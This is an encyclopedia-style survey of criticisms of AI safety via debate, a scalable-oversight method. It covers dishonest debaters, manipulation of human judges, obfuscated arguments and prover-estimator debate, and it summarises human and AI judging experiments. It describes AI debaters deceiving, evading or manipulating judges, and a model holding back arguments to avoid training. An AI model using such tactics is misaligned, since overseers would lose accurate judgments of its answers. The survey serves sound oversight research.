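# Objections to AI safety via debate: persuasion, dishonest equilibria and judge manipulation

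## The 2018 proposal and the first objections to it

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two copies of a system argue against each other, a person or a weaker AI model picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* while working at the AI company OpenAI. Debate belongs to the field of scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do.

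The proposal addresses a weakness in a common training method, in which people compare a system's outputs and reward the ones they prefer. This works for teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, which anyone can judge even if few could program it. It fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong and need criticising in turn, and continuing this exchange leads to a debate.

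Critics say that persuasive arguments may beat true ones, that training may settle on dishonest strategies, and that a capable debater can exploit a judge's biases. "AI safety via debate", the 2018 paper that proposed the method, raised early versions of all three objections.

### How the game works

In the 2018 proposal, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The debaters improve through self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts would judge most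 of the debates. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels sure, because the judge felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through. Changing the line of argument counts as defeat, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

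This strictness allows a short debate to stand in for a long one. The full case for an answer is a tree of points, rebuttals and counter-rebuttals, far too large for a person to read, and a debate follows one path through it. If Bob is a strong player and wants to win, he will attack the weakest point he can find, so his failure is evidence about all the points he didn't attack. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game between two Go masters and counts the score at the end learns something about the opening position that no amateur could work out alone.

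A counting problem shows how debate can work without persuasion. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues generalise this through an analogy with complexity theory. With a judge who can run only quick checks, debate under perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory, however long they take, whereas a judge who checks one system's answer directly can handle only problems in NP. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge has limited powers but never makes an error.

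With real debaters and human judges, the proposal depends on a claim that "AI safety via debate" calls empirical: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the authors hope that honesty is the equilibrium of the game, meaning that neither debater could gain by changing its strategy while the other stayed honest. A liar facing a competent opponent would lose, so both debaters would do best to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

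The paper's one formal experiment gives the claim some support. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. A search procedure chose both players' moves. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% after a debate, and with four pixels it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Much of the gain depended on requiring the dishonest player to name a digit in advance. Without that requirement, the honest player won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games.

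Neither player could fake a pixel, so the experiment leaves out false statements, which are most of what people worry about in a debate. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly across the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. "AI safety via debate" attributes this to a rule that players could reveal only non-black pixels, which kept the honest player from showing a dark spot where an 8 would be white, but the liar had still found where this particular judge was weak.

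### The authors' own worries

"AI safety via debate" lists belief bias first, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge accepts. Bob can follow only one path through the tree of possible arguments, and his rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. The paper suggests taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, changing the instructions, training the judges, or at least learning which questions people judge badly. These are reasonable measures against individual error, but a majority vote does little against a bias that all the judges share. The paper also concedes that the best debaters would learn to work on the judge's bias, for better or worse.

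*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up essay, argued that only experiments on people could settle such questions. Irving has since explained why the problem arises before any question about training. A judge who worked through every branch of the tree, with no debaters to choose the path, could still reach wrong answers if people are systematically biased, and a debate that imitated this process perfectly would reach them too.

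A judge may also be unable to follow the debate. "AI safety via debate" imagines a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to one inference, which the judge may be able to check as a matter of logic without knowing what the terms mean. Alice cannot then retreat to another lemma, because she has committed to where the first error is. The paper expects this to leave readers uneasy, and asks whether a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. The fallback is to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. The right balance is hard to find because nobody can fully measure it. Developers would notice debaters pleading ignorance all the time, but they might not notice a debater who should have done so and didn't.

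Another objection is that training may not reach optimal play. No practical system plays perfectly, and the paper calls the hope that nearly perfect players will be nearly honest "far from a solid argument". Training might also cycle. Both debaters could learn honesty, then lose the skill of exposing lies because they never meet any, at which point one could go back to lying and win for a while. Developers can keep a pool of older opponents to prevent this, as DeepMind did for the first version of its Go program AlphaGo, though later versions managed without one. OpenAI acknowledged in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, that it had no theoretical guarantee that self-play would lead to optimal play or correct statements.

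The most alarming worry is that a debater might use text alone to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. *AI safety via debate* considers it unlikely that one short sentence could do this. If statements are short, an attack needs several of them, and the opposing debater can win by exposing it partway through. The paper also concedes an "uneasy dichotomy". Debate is safe if the debaters stay honest throughout training, or if it is robust enough to correct a sudden defection, but if only the first condition holds, one large disturbance could end that honesty.

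"AI safety via debate" shares the general unease about training machines to be convincing, but concludes that the obvious fixes make matters worse. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would need a definition of honesty that nobody has, and it would let them collude on a consistent lie. The paper points out that no debater has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer, and that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, already produces systems that fool the process that rewards them. It also proposes letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works, and argues that this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute". A debater that knows its opponent is lying would still have to convince the judge.

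### Can an opponent expose every trick in time?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, questioned this point in an online discussion of the paper in 2018. To stop an attack on the judge, Bob has to notice the same weakness that Alice noticed, recognise that she is using it, and persuade the judge before the attack takes effect. Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that all of this is possible for every human weakness. The authors had suggested that an early hack might be noticeable, for instance because a debater always won when it moved first. Wei Dai replied that such a debater might win whether it moved first or second, or might use the trick only where it could be mistaken for ordinary argument. A judge's weakness for conspiracy theories, for example, may show only on questions about history or current events.

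Keeping statements short for security also has a drawback. In the complexity analogy, statements may grow with the size of the question. If they stay short, a large question needs many rounds, and if the number of rounds is also small, the game favours answers that can be defended briefly. Wei Dai gave the example of debaters asked for a computer program. Without room to argue about good design, they would write small, fast programs, because those qualities are easy to demonstrate.

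Irving accepted the point about security and the analogy. He said that one could equally call the bias towards briefly defensible answers a bias towards answers in which people can be confident, and that what matters is whether the game produces misleading answers or merely less precise ones. Christiano went further, saying he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". The paper's wording had been a compromise among its authors, though it was not far from Christiano's own view that short statements help without solving the problem.

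A later commenter pointed out that a debater about to lose could misuse this remedy by accusing its opponent of hacking the judge's mind and urging the judge to stop reading. The judge would then have to either read text that may be dangerous to hear the other side, or give the win to whichever debater made the accusation first. No one in these exchanges proposed a rule for that situation.

The dispute resumed in 2025 over *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote at the UK's AI Security Institute. The sketch lists "good human input" among the assumptions that debate needs, meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up. Wei Dai worried that debaters would push judges, by accident or on purpose, towards questions unlike any they had considered, where people fall back on slow and fragile philosophical reasoning.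 Irving broadly agreed. He proposed looking for versions of debate that report uncertainty when the questions are too unfamiliar, and conceded that the method would not be competitive if all the useful questions were of that kind. This position, which gives up some answers to protect against false ones, is more modest than the 2018 one and easier to defend.

Another commenter there doubted that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". One of the sketch's authors replied that if a single inconsistency can lose the debate, a debater can't hide one among many claims, the way people do in ordinary debates. But the author was "pretty unsure" whether this would work.

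### Answers that rest on many weak points

Wei Dai's other objection is that the game penalizes an honest debater for making many points, even without manipulation. Some true conclusions rest on twenty modest pieces of evidence, none of them decisive. Such conclusions seem impossible to defend if Bob needs to defeat only one point, so the paper proposes that debaters state their confidence in each point and attack only overconfidence. But an honest Alice with limited time will misjudge her confidence in both directions. Bob can choose half of her points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the one where she was most overconfident. If her errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest overestimate among twenty points will be nearly two standard deviations on average, even though her average error is zero.

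She could answer that she had reasoned as well as her time allowed. The judge would then need a standard for good reasoning under limited resources, and it is unclear where that would come from. Christiano was relatively optimistic about a fix. He suggested training a model to predict the outcome of a debate on each smaller question, so that the result would not depend on the one point Bob picked. "AI safety via debate" partly anticipates this difficulty, saying that zooming in on a single consideration works when the pieces of evidence combine by something as simple as addition, and that the general case is uncertain.

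### Ngo and Yudkowsky on human reasoning

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued for debate in 2021 after having doubted it. Ngo had thought that debates among people are a poor guide to truth, but now considered the comparison misleading. Human debaters are not strong enough for one lost exchange to be much evidence about all the exchanges they did not have, though stronger debaters might be. Ngo also drew on the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who hold that human reasoning evolved for justifying ourselves to others and assessing their arguments more than for making discoveries alone. If reasoning evolved among people trying to win arguments and still produced science, it can find truth even under poor incentives.

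Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the evolutionary premise, as Ngo had first worded it, obviously false. He argued that producing a new kind of argument brings no advantage until listeners can be swayed by it, and that the first person to find such arguments compelling would, if anything, misjudge what persuades everyone else. He concluded that the ability to recognise good arguments must have brought some other advantage. If arguments had served only to persuade, he added, nothing would explain why the ones that persuade us can also be used to build a spaceship. Ngo agreed with that last point and amended the essay to say that listeners had evolved to sort better arguments from worse while speakers tried to convince them.

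The second half of Yudkowsky's comment is a stronger objection. Yudkowsky argues that people's resistance to bad arguments roughly matches the persuaders their ancestors met, so a much stronger search for convincing sentences should overcome it. In Yudkowsky's model, a sentence's rating U equals its true quality V plus an error D. Suppose V and D are independent and normally distributed around zero. If both have a variance of 1, a sentence with a rating of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the error's variance is 10 instead, a sentence with a rating of 11 has an expected quality of only 1. Real errors are likely to cause more trouble than this, because they can be huge for unusual sentences that only a strong search would find.

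Yudkowsky's imagined system faces no opponent when it speaks to its rater, whereas debate adds one who gains by exposing errors. But the same rating also selects the opponent's replies, so training searches for sentences that exploit the judge on both sides. One participant accepted this whole argument and still favoured debate, hoping it would let people reliably judge more complex arguments and would fail only after it had helped researchers find something better. Another drew the opposite lesson from the comparison with Go, arguing that the rules of Go are fixed and sound, whereas a judge with exploitable habits amounts to a game with faulty rules, and that repairing the judge would then be the hard part.

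### Must a refuter do more than find holes?

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn wrote a critique of debate as his final project for a course on AI safety. He gave the example of trying to convince someone from the year 1800 that one had played a video game that morning. This would require explaining electricity, computers and the internet, but an opponent could deny it without explaining anything. More generally, a simple falsehood may take one sentence to state when the truth takes a course of study to understand, so a debater who wants to win will choose the falsehood.

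Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the judge never has to learn the full explanation. A debate about electricity might come down to whether two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other, which a person in 1800 could test. If Alice offers a simple falsehood, Bob can name one of its implications that is wrong. Alice must then deny the implication, defend it, show that her answer holds despite the correction, or concede. Hobbhahn withdrew most of the critique after seeing that a refuter can keep finding errors in the false account and does not have to present the true one in a single step. The two agreed that whether debate works depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

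The reply works well against a falsehood with an implication the judge can check at once. It is weaker in the case Hobbhahn held on to longest, where the accepted physics is wrong and both debaters know it. Bob needs a statement to expose each hole in Alice's case, and Alice can answer with one that sounds like what the judge learned at school. Shah agreed that a short debate on such a question rewards deception. Bob therefore needs a patient judge and a long exchange, but *AI safety via debate* relies on short statements to defend against manipulation. As a check, the paper proposes asking the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it settles. That would catch a judge who keeps swinging back and forth, but not one who settled early on the falsehood.

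The judge's prior beliefs are a separate obstacle, which more patience does not remove. Pointing out a hole in an argument helps only if the judge agrees that it is a hole. From 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and many of them supposed that an unseen planet was responsible. This was reasonable, because the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune. The anomaly became decisive evidence against Newton's theory only after Einstein's theory explained it in 1915. A sensible judge with a well-tested belief will often do the same and wait for an alternative explanation. Bob would then have to give the long explanation that he was supposed to be able to postpone.

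Alice can look for holes too. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay from December 2020, allows that every argument, even a true one, might have a "pseudo-defeater", a bad rebuttal that at first convinces the judge. If so, true and false answers may be equally open to attack, and finding holes gives the honest side no special advantage. Shah's reply also requires Bob to be able to find the flaw, and Shah acknowledged elsewhere that obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, are likely to be a problem.

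## Why honest play may not be the winning strategy

The 2018 proposal rested on the hope that honesty would be the winning strategy for perfect debaters, because a lie should be harder to defend than to refute. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, used a simple mathematical model to show that the truth can lose even when both debaters play perfectly and neither says anything false.

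### A model in which nobody lies

In this model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of numbers, or features, and the answer to the question depends on them. Both debaters see the whole list. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. Lying about a feature does not help a debater, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about which worlds are likely and updates them correctly, except that the judge ignores why the debaters chose to reveal those features. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

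If the answer depends on no more than N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal, the correct answer wins because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Suppose the question is whether twenty switches are all on. Each was equally likely to be on or off, and all twenty are on. With ten turns, the honest debater can show only ten of them, and the other debater talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that all twenty are on at 1 in 1,024, so the wrong answer wins.

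Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. Other questions make the debate unstable. If the judge must say whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, a single hidden switch leaves the judge at 50%. A judge who expects most switches to be off does worse, because each switch a debater reveals to be on moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem with the true answer, which the opponent then needs one or more turns to explain away.

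The judge is more likely to reach the truth when the pieces of evidence are independent, like questionnaire replies from people who have never met. Each piece then shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount in log-odds, and each debater presents the strongest pieces available. The remaining error depends only on how much more unpresented evidence one side has than the other. The order of speaking makes no difference in this case, which suggests that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if swapping the order changes the result a lot.

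All of this assumes a judge with accurate starting beliefs. Kovařík and Carey expect that with a biased judge, the model's worst-case failures might become normal. They also expect problems that the model leaves out. A debater might find the human equivalent of a software bug, or try to bribe or threaten the judge. It would not need to be able to follow through, as long as the judge believed that it could.

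The model is more restrictive than the 2018 proposal in one respect, because its debaters can only reveal features and cannot make general claims. If they could, the honest debater could say that all twenty switches are on and challenge the opponent to name one that is off. Kovařík and Carey consider general claims critical to debate's success, but such claims help only if the rules can hold a dishonest debater to what it has said.

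### Three tricks and their remedies

A team at OpenAI ran into this problem with human debaters in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about short, tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Two people who understood the problem argued before a judge who did not, and one of them defended a wrong answer. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team changed the rules whenever a debate failed and ran few statistical comparisons, so its findings are mostly about tactics and show little about how often each one works.

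The simplest tactic was evasion. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what uneven density meant, then asked a different question to take control of the discussion. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters make a few claims and object to each other's, and one disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round, which should concern something very narrow, wins the debate.

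Dishonest debaters could shift the meaning of narrow claims. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking.

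The remedy is cross-examination. Developers save a copy of an AI debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know what was said afterward. The opponent can then attack the step that fails under that meaning or, if the copy's answers are inconsistent, show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this also extends debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class of problems called NEXP. But cross-examination also rewards a debater for coordinating with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium and warned that training on it might be unstable.

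Rewarding debaters for winning can encourage overconfidence. Suppose the honest estimate that something will happen is 98%, and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever forecast looks better afterwards, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. In *Debate update*, their account of the work up to December 2020, Barnes and Christiano therefore score each forecast by how much probability it gave to what happened, and train debaters to maximise their average score instead of their number of wins. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerated forecast scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the event happens and about 5.3 points less when it does not, so on average it scores about 0.09 points less.

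### A flaw that neither debater can find

While playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes encountered the problem that the team could not fix. The honest side knew the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the water squirts farther from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

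Barnes and Christiano illustrate such obfuscated arguments with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The debate is over whether it has any smaller factors. The honest debater applies a quick mathematical test showing that it does, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot reliably say which without being able to factor RSA-2048, which neither debater can do. Splitting the range again does not help. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere.

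Suppose a false argument has 1,000 steps and a single flaw, and neither debater knows where it is. If the judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the flaw is 2%. The other 98% of the time, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as with a sound argument. A judge who was 50% confident that the argument was sound should then be only 50.5% confident. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. If the rules accept any argument in which the opponent cannot show a flaw, this one nearly always wins. But rejecting every argument that the opponent says must be flawed somewhere would make long honest arguments lose too.

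Barnes and Christiano did not think RSA-2048 would cause trouble, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. In physics, honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had been studying. To build one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. The honest arguments were also long and fragile, and two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half written out. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence comes mainly from the people who built the arguments.

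If obfuscation is common, it undermines the main attraction of debate, which is that a judge can verify an enormous argument through a short exchange. That works only if someone knows where the argument is weakest. Otherwise, the judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably reveal any failure, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. If the debaters can check every step, they may as well write out the whole argument and have a model trained to imitate a human check it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could still handle arguments too long for an unaided person, but perhaps only ones that are small compared with the computation used in training. They believed that such arguments could not justify many important decisions.

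### Prover-estimator debate

UK AISI sets two requirements for a debate game in its 2025 safety case sketch. The first, honesty, is that no dishonest answer earns more than an honest one when both debaters play their best strategies. The second, efficiency, is that this also holds for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training can reach the equilibrium. The 2018 theory relied on unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments are a problem for the second requirement.

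*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, first published in 2023) removed the assumption that an honest debater can simulate an exponential number of steps. Under its rules, an honest debater with limited computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the full argument. For a large computer program, they would have to explain every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate therefore avoids obfuscation by requiring the whole argument instead of a short path through it.

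Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep that short path by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks claims into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
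3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 with that one.
5. At the end, human judgment settles the last subclaim.

In each round, a random draw from Bob's probabilities determines which subclaims count as true, and therefore whether the claim above them counts as true (1) or false (0). If Alice said Bob's earlier probability for that claim was too low, she earns the result minus that probability. If she said it was too high, she earns the probability minus the result. Suppose Bob gave the claim a 90% chance, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 60%. Alice earns 0.3 on average if she said 90% was too high, and loses 0.3 on average if she said it was too low. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the random draw. The stakes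 grow by a fixed factor, ρ, from each round to the next. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer, which gives her a reason to answer correctly when Bob's estimates are good.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, one of which is false. Neither debater knows which one. Under the older rules, Bob had to find the false subclaim. Under the newer rules, he can say that the original claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she picks a subclaim for the human judge and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, an average of zero. She gains on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

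Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. For any fixed strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only modestly more computing power and gives probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The proof doesn't give a practical way to train this Bob, because the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers. The computing power he needs also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. It includes a factor of 2^(3n) for n subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice has to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

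### The price of stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same defence against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can insist that one of them is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice knows they are all true, but whichever subclaim she picks, Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are arranged. A large error about the conclusion then requires an error at least 1/ρ as large about some subclaim, and the rising stakes make up for the difference.

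For example, suppose the claim is that most published studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. The majority disappears only if a quarter of the favourable studies are overturned, so the argument is stable with ρ equal to 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough for at least one to be wrong every time.

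The value of ρ determines how many fewer debates training needs under prover-estimator debate. For example, an argument might have 1,000 basic steps, with each claim splitting into ten subclaims over three levels. If Bob challenges subclaims at random under the older rules, training needs about 1,000 debates to expose a single flaw. With prover-estimator debate, a useful training signal requires on the order of ρ cubed debates, or 64 if ρ is 4. If every step must be correct, ρ is 10 and training again needs about 1,000 debates.

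Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. If Alice's only argument for a true answer is unstable, she loses, so the protocol gives up some true answers but does not reward false ones. She must also be able to answer every subclaim herself. Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly at an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors found and corrected. The guarantee covers average payoffs over many questions, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

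An equilibrium also helps only if training reaches it. A model might hold back winning arguments so that training does not reinforce them, and UK AISI lists guarantees against this as an open problem. One idea is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is evidence she was not holding back.

### How much the new protocol settles

Beth Barnes, who had worked on the human debates, commented on the online announcement of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked Barnes to explain and suggested two possible reasons. Barnes might already have known that obfuscation only stops true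 arguments from winning, in which case most other people who knew about the problem should still change their minds. Or Barnes might think that Bob's strategy was too inefficient to matter in practice.

Barnes replied that the problem had always been about true arguments. Anyone can avoid rewarding obfuscated lies by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. Barnes also told another commenter that the stability condition ruled out arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be correct. Barnes was referring to the original definition. The corrected one allows such arguments, but with a ρ so high that the protocol has little advantage over random checks, so Barnes's objection still has force.

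How often true answers have stable arguments remains an empirical question. Barnes allowed that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Pfau called the empirical question a priority and suggested testing it with debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, before a judge who cannot see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from their sense of what makes a proof natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

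A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the proof assumes both have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would. A stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot answer.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if a protocol always produced the right verdict, debaters could still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, and so influence what the judge believes about other matters.

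## Tests of whether debate misleads its judges

Proofs about debate mostly assume a reliable judge. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether human and AI judges get closer to the truth by reading debates. The debaters in these experiments were people or AI models told to argue well but not trained to win.

### Hiding a text from the judge

To test debate, an experimenter needs questions that the debaters can answer but the judge cannot, along with a reliable answer key. Many studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters read the story and defend different answers, one of which is correct. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

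*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares debate with a judge who answers alone and with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where the person rating an answer hears no opposing case. Experimenters usually have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%.

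Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that debate's advantage over consultancy comes from experiments with this rule. In practice, AI models are often right more than half the time, and people who know this tend to defer to them. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues showed 106 people an AI model's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation, and let them check the answers online. The participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, the model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could talk to it and 73% for people who also read a one-turn debate. Those who read the debate would have done at least as well by copying the model.

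### The early results

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on human judges in 2022 and found that neither helped them judge which answer was right.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success using skilled people as debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, where many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that a consultant leaves out. But the judges started with no strong opinion about the stories, so the experiment did not test belief bias.

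In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that making AI debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. This is the best early evidence for the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If persuasion worked equally well for right and wrong answers, more persuasive debaters should not have improved the judges' accuracy.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues similarly found that judges did better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The researchers expected this from an adversarial game, since a stronger liar also meets a stronger opponent, but they assumed that both debaters would really try to win.

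When only the debaters can read a text, they have an advantage in information, which is easier to pass on than an advantage in reasoning. If the judge wants to know who entered the house, the honest debater can quote the relevant line. But if the judge can read every line of a computer program and still cannot see that it fails on an unusual input, the debater has to supply reasoning that the judge can follow. Future AI systems will probably have both advantages, and success with quotations is weak evidence about how well debate works when the advantage is in reasoning.

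Kenton and colleagues therefore added problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with no hidden text. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller there, and debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. This may be because developers train AI models to answer questions, not to judge debates. Most of these early debates were also free-form, without the rules that Barnes and colleagues had introduced to stop debaters from evading questions or shifting the meaning of their claims. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format.

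### How often debate corrects judges and how often it misleads them

Overall accuracy can rise even when a debate leads some judges to abandon the right answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) counted changes both to and from the right answer. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The study analysed 507 human judgments. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

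In the main debate condition, 92 people chose a statement before and after the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, meaning a change this large would occur less than 3% of the time if debate had no effect). Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong (35%) and misled four of the 38 who had been right (11%).

Consultancy misled about as many judges as it corrected. Of 80 judges, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. It rose less after debates, from 58 to 68.

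These figures favour debate, but the debate group finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. The debate group had also happened to start ten points behind. Even after debate, judges who began with the wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time, up from 20% but still worse than guessing. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to other questions.

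Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models less capable than the debaters. The table shows results for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
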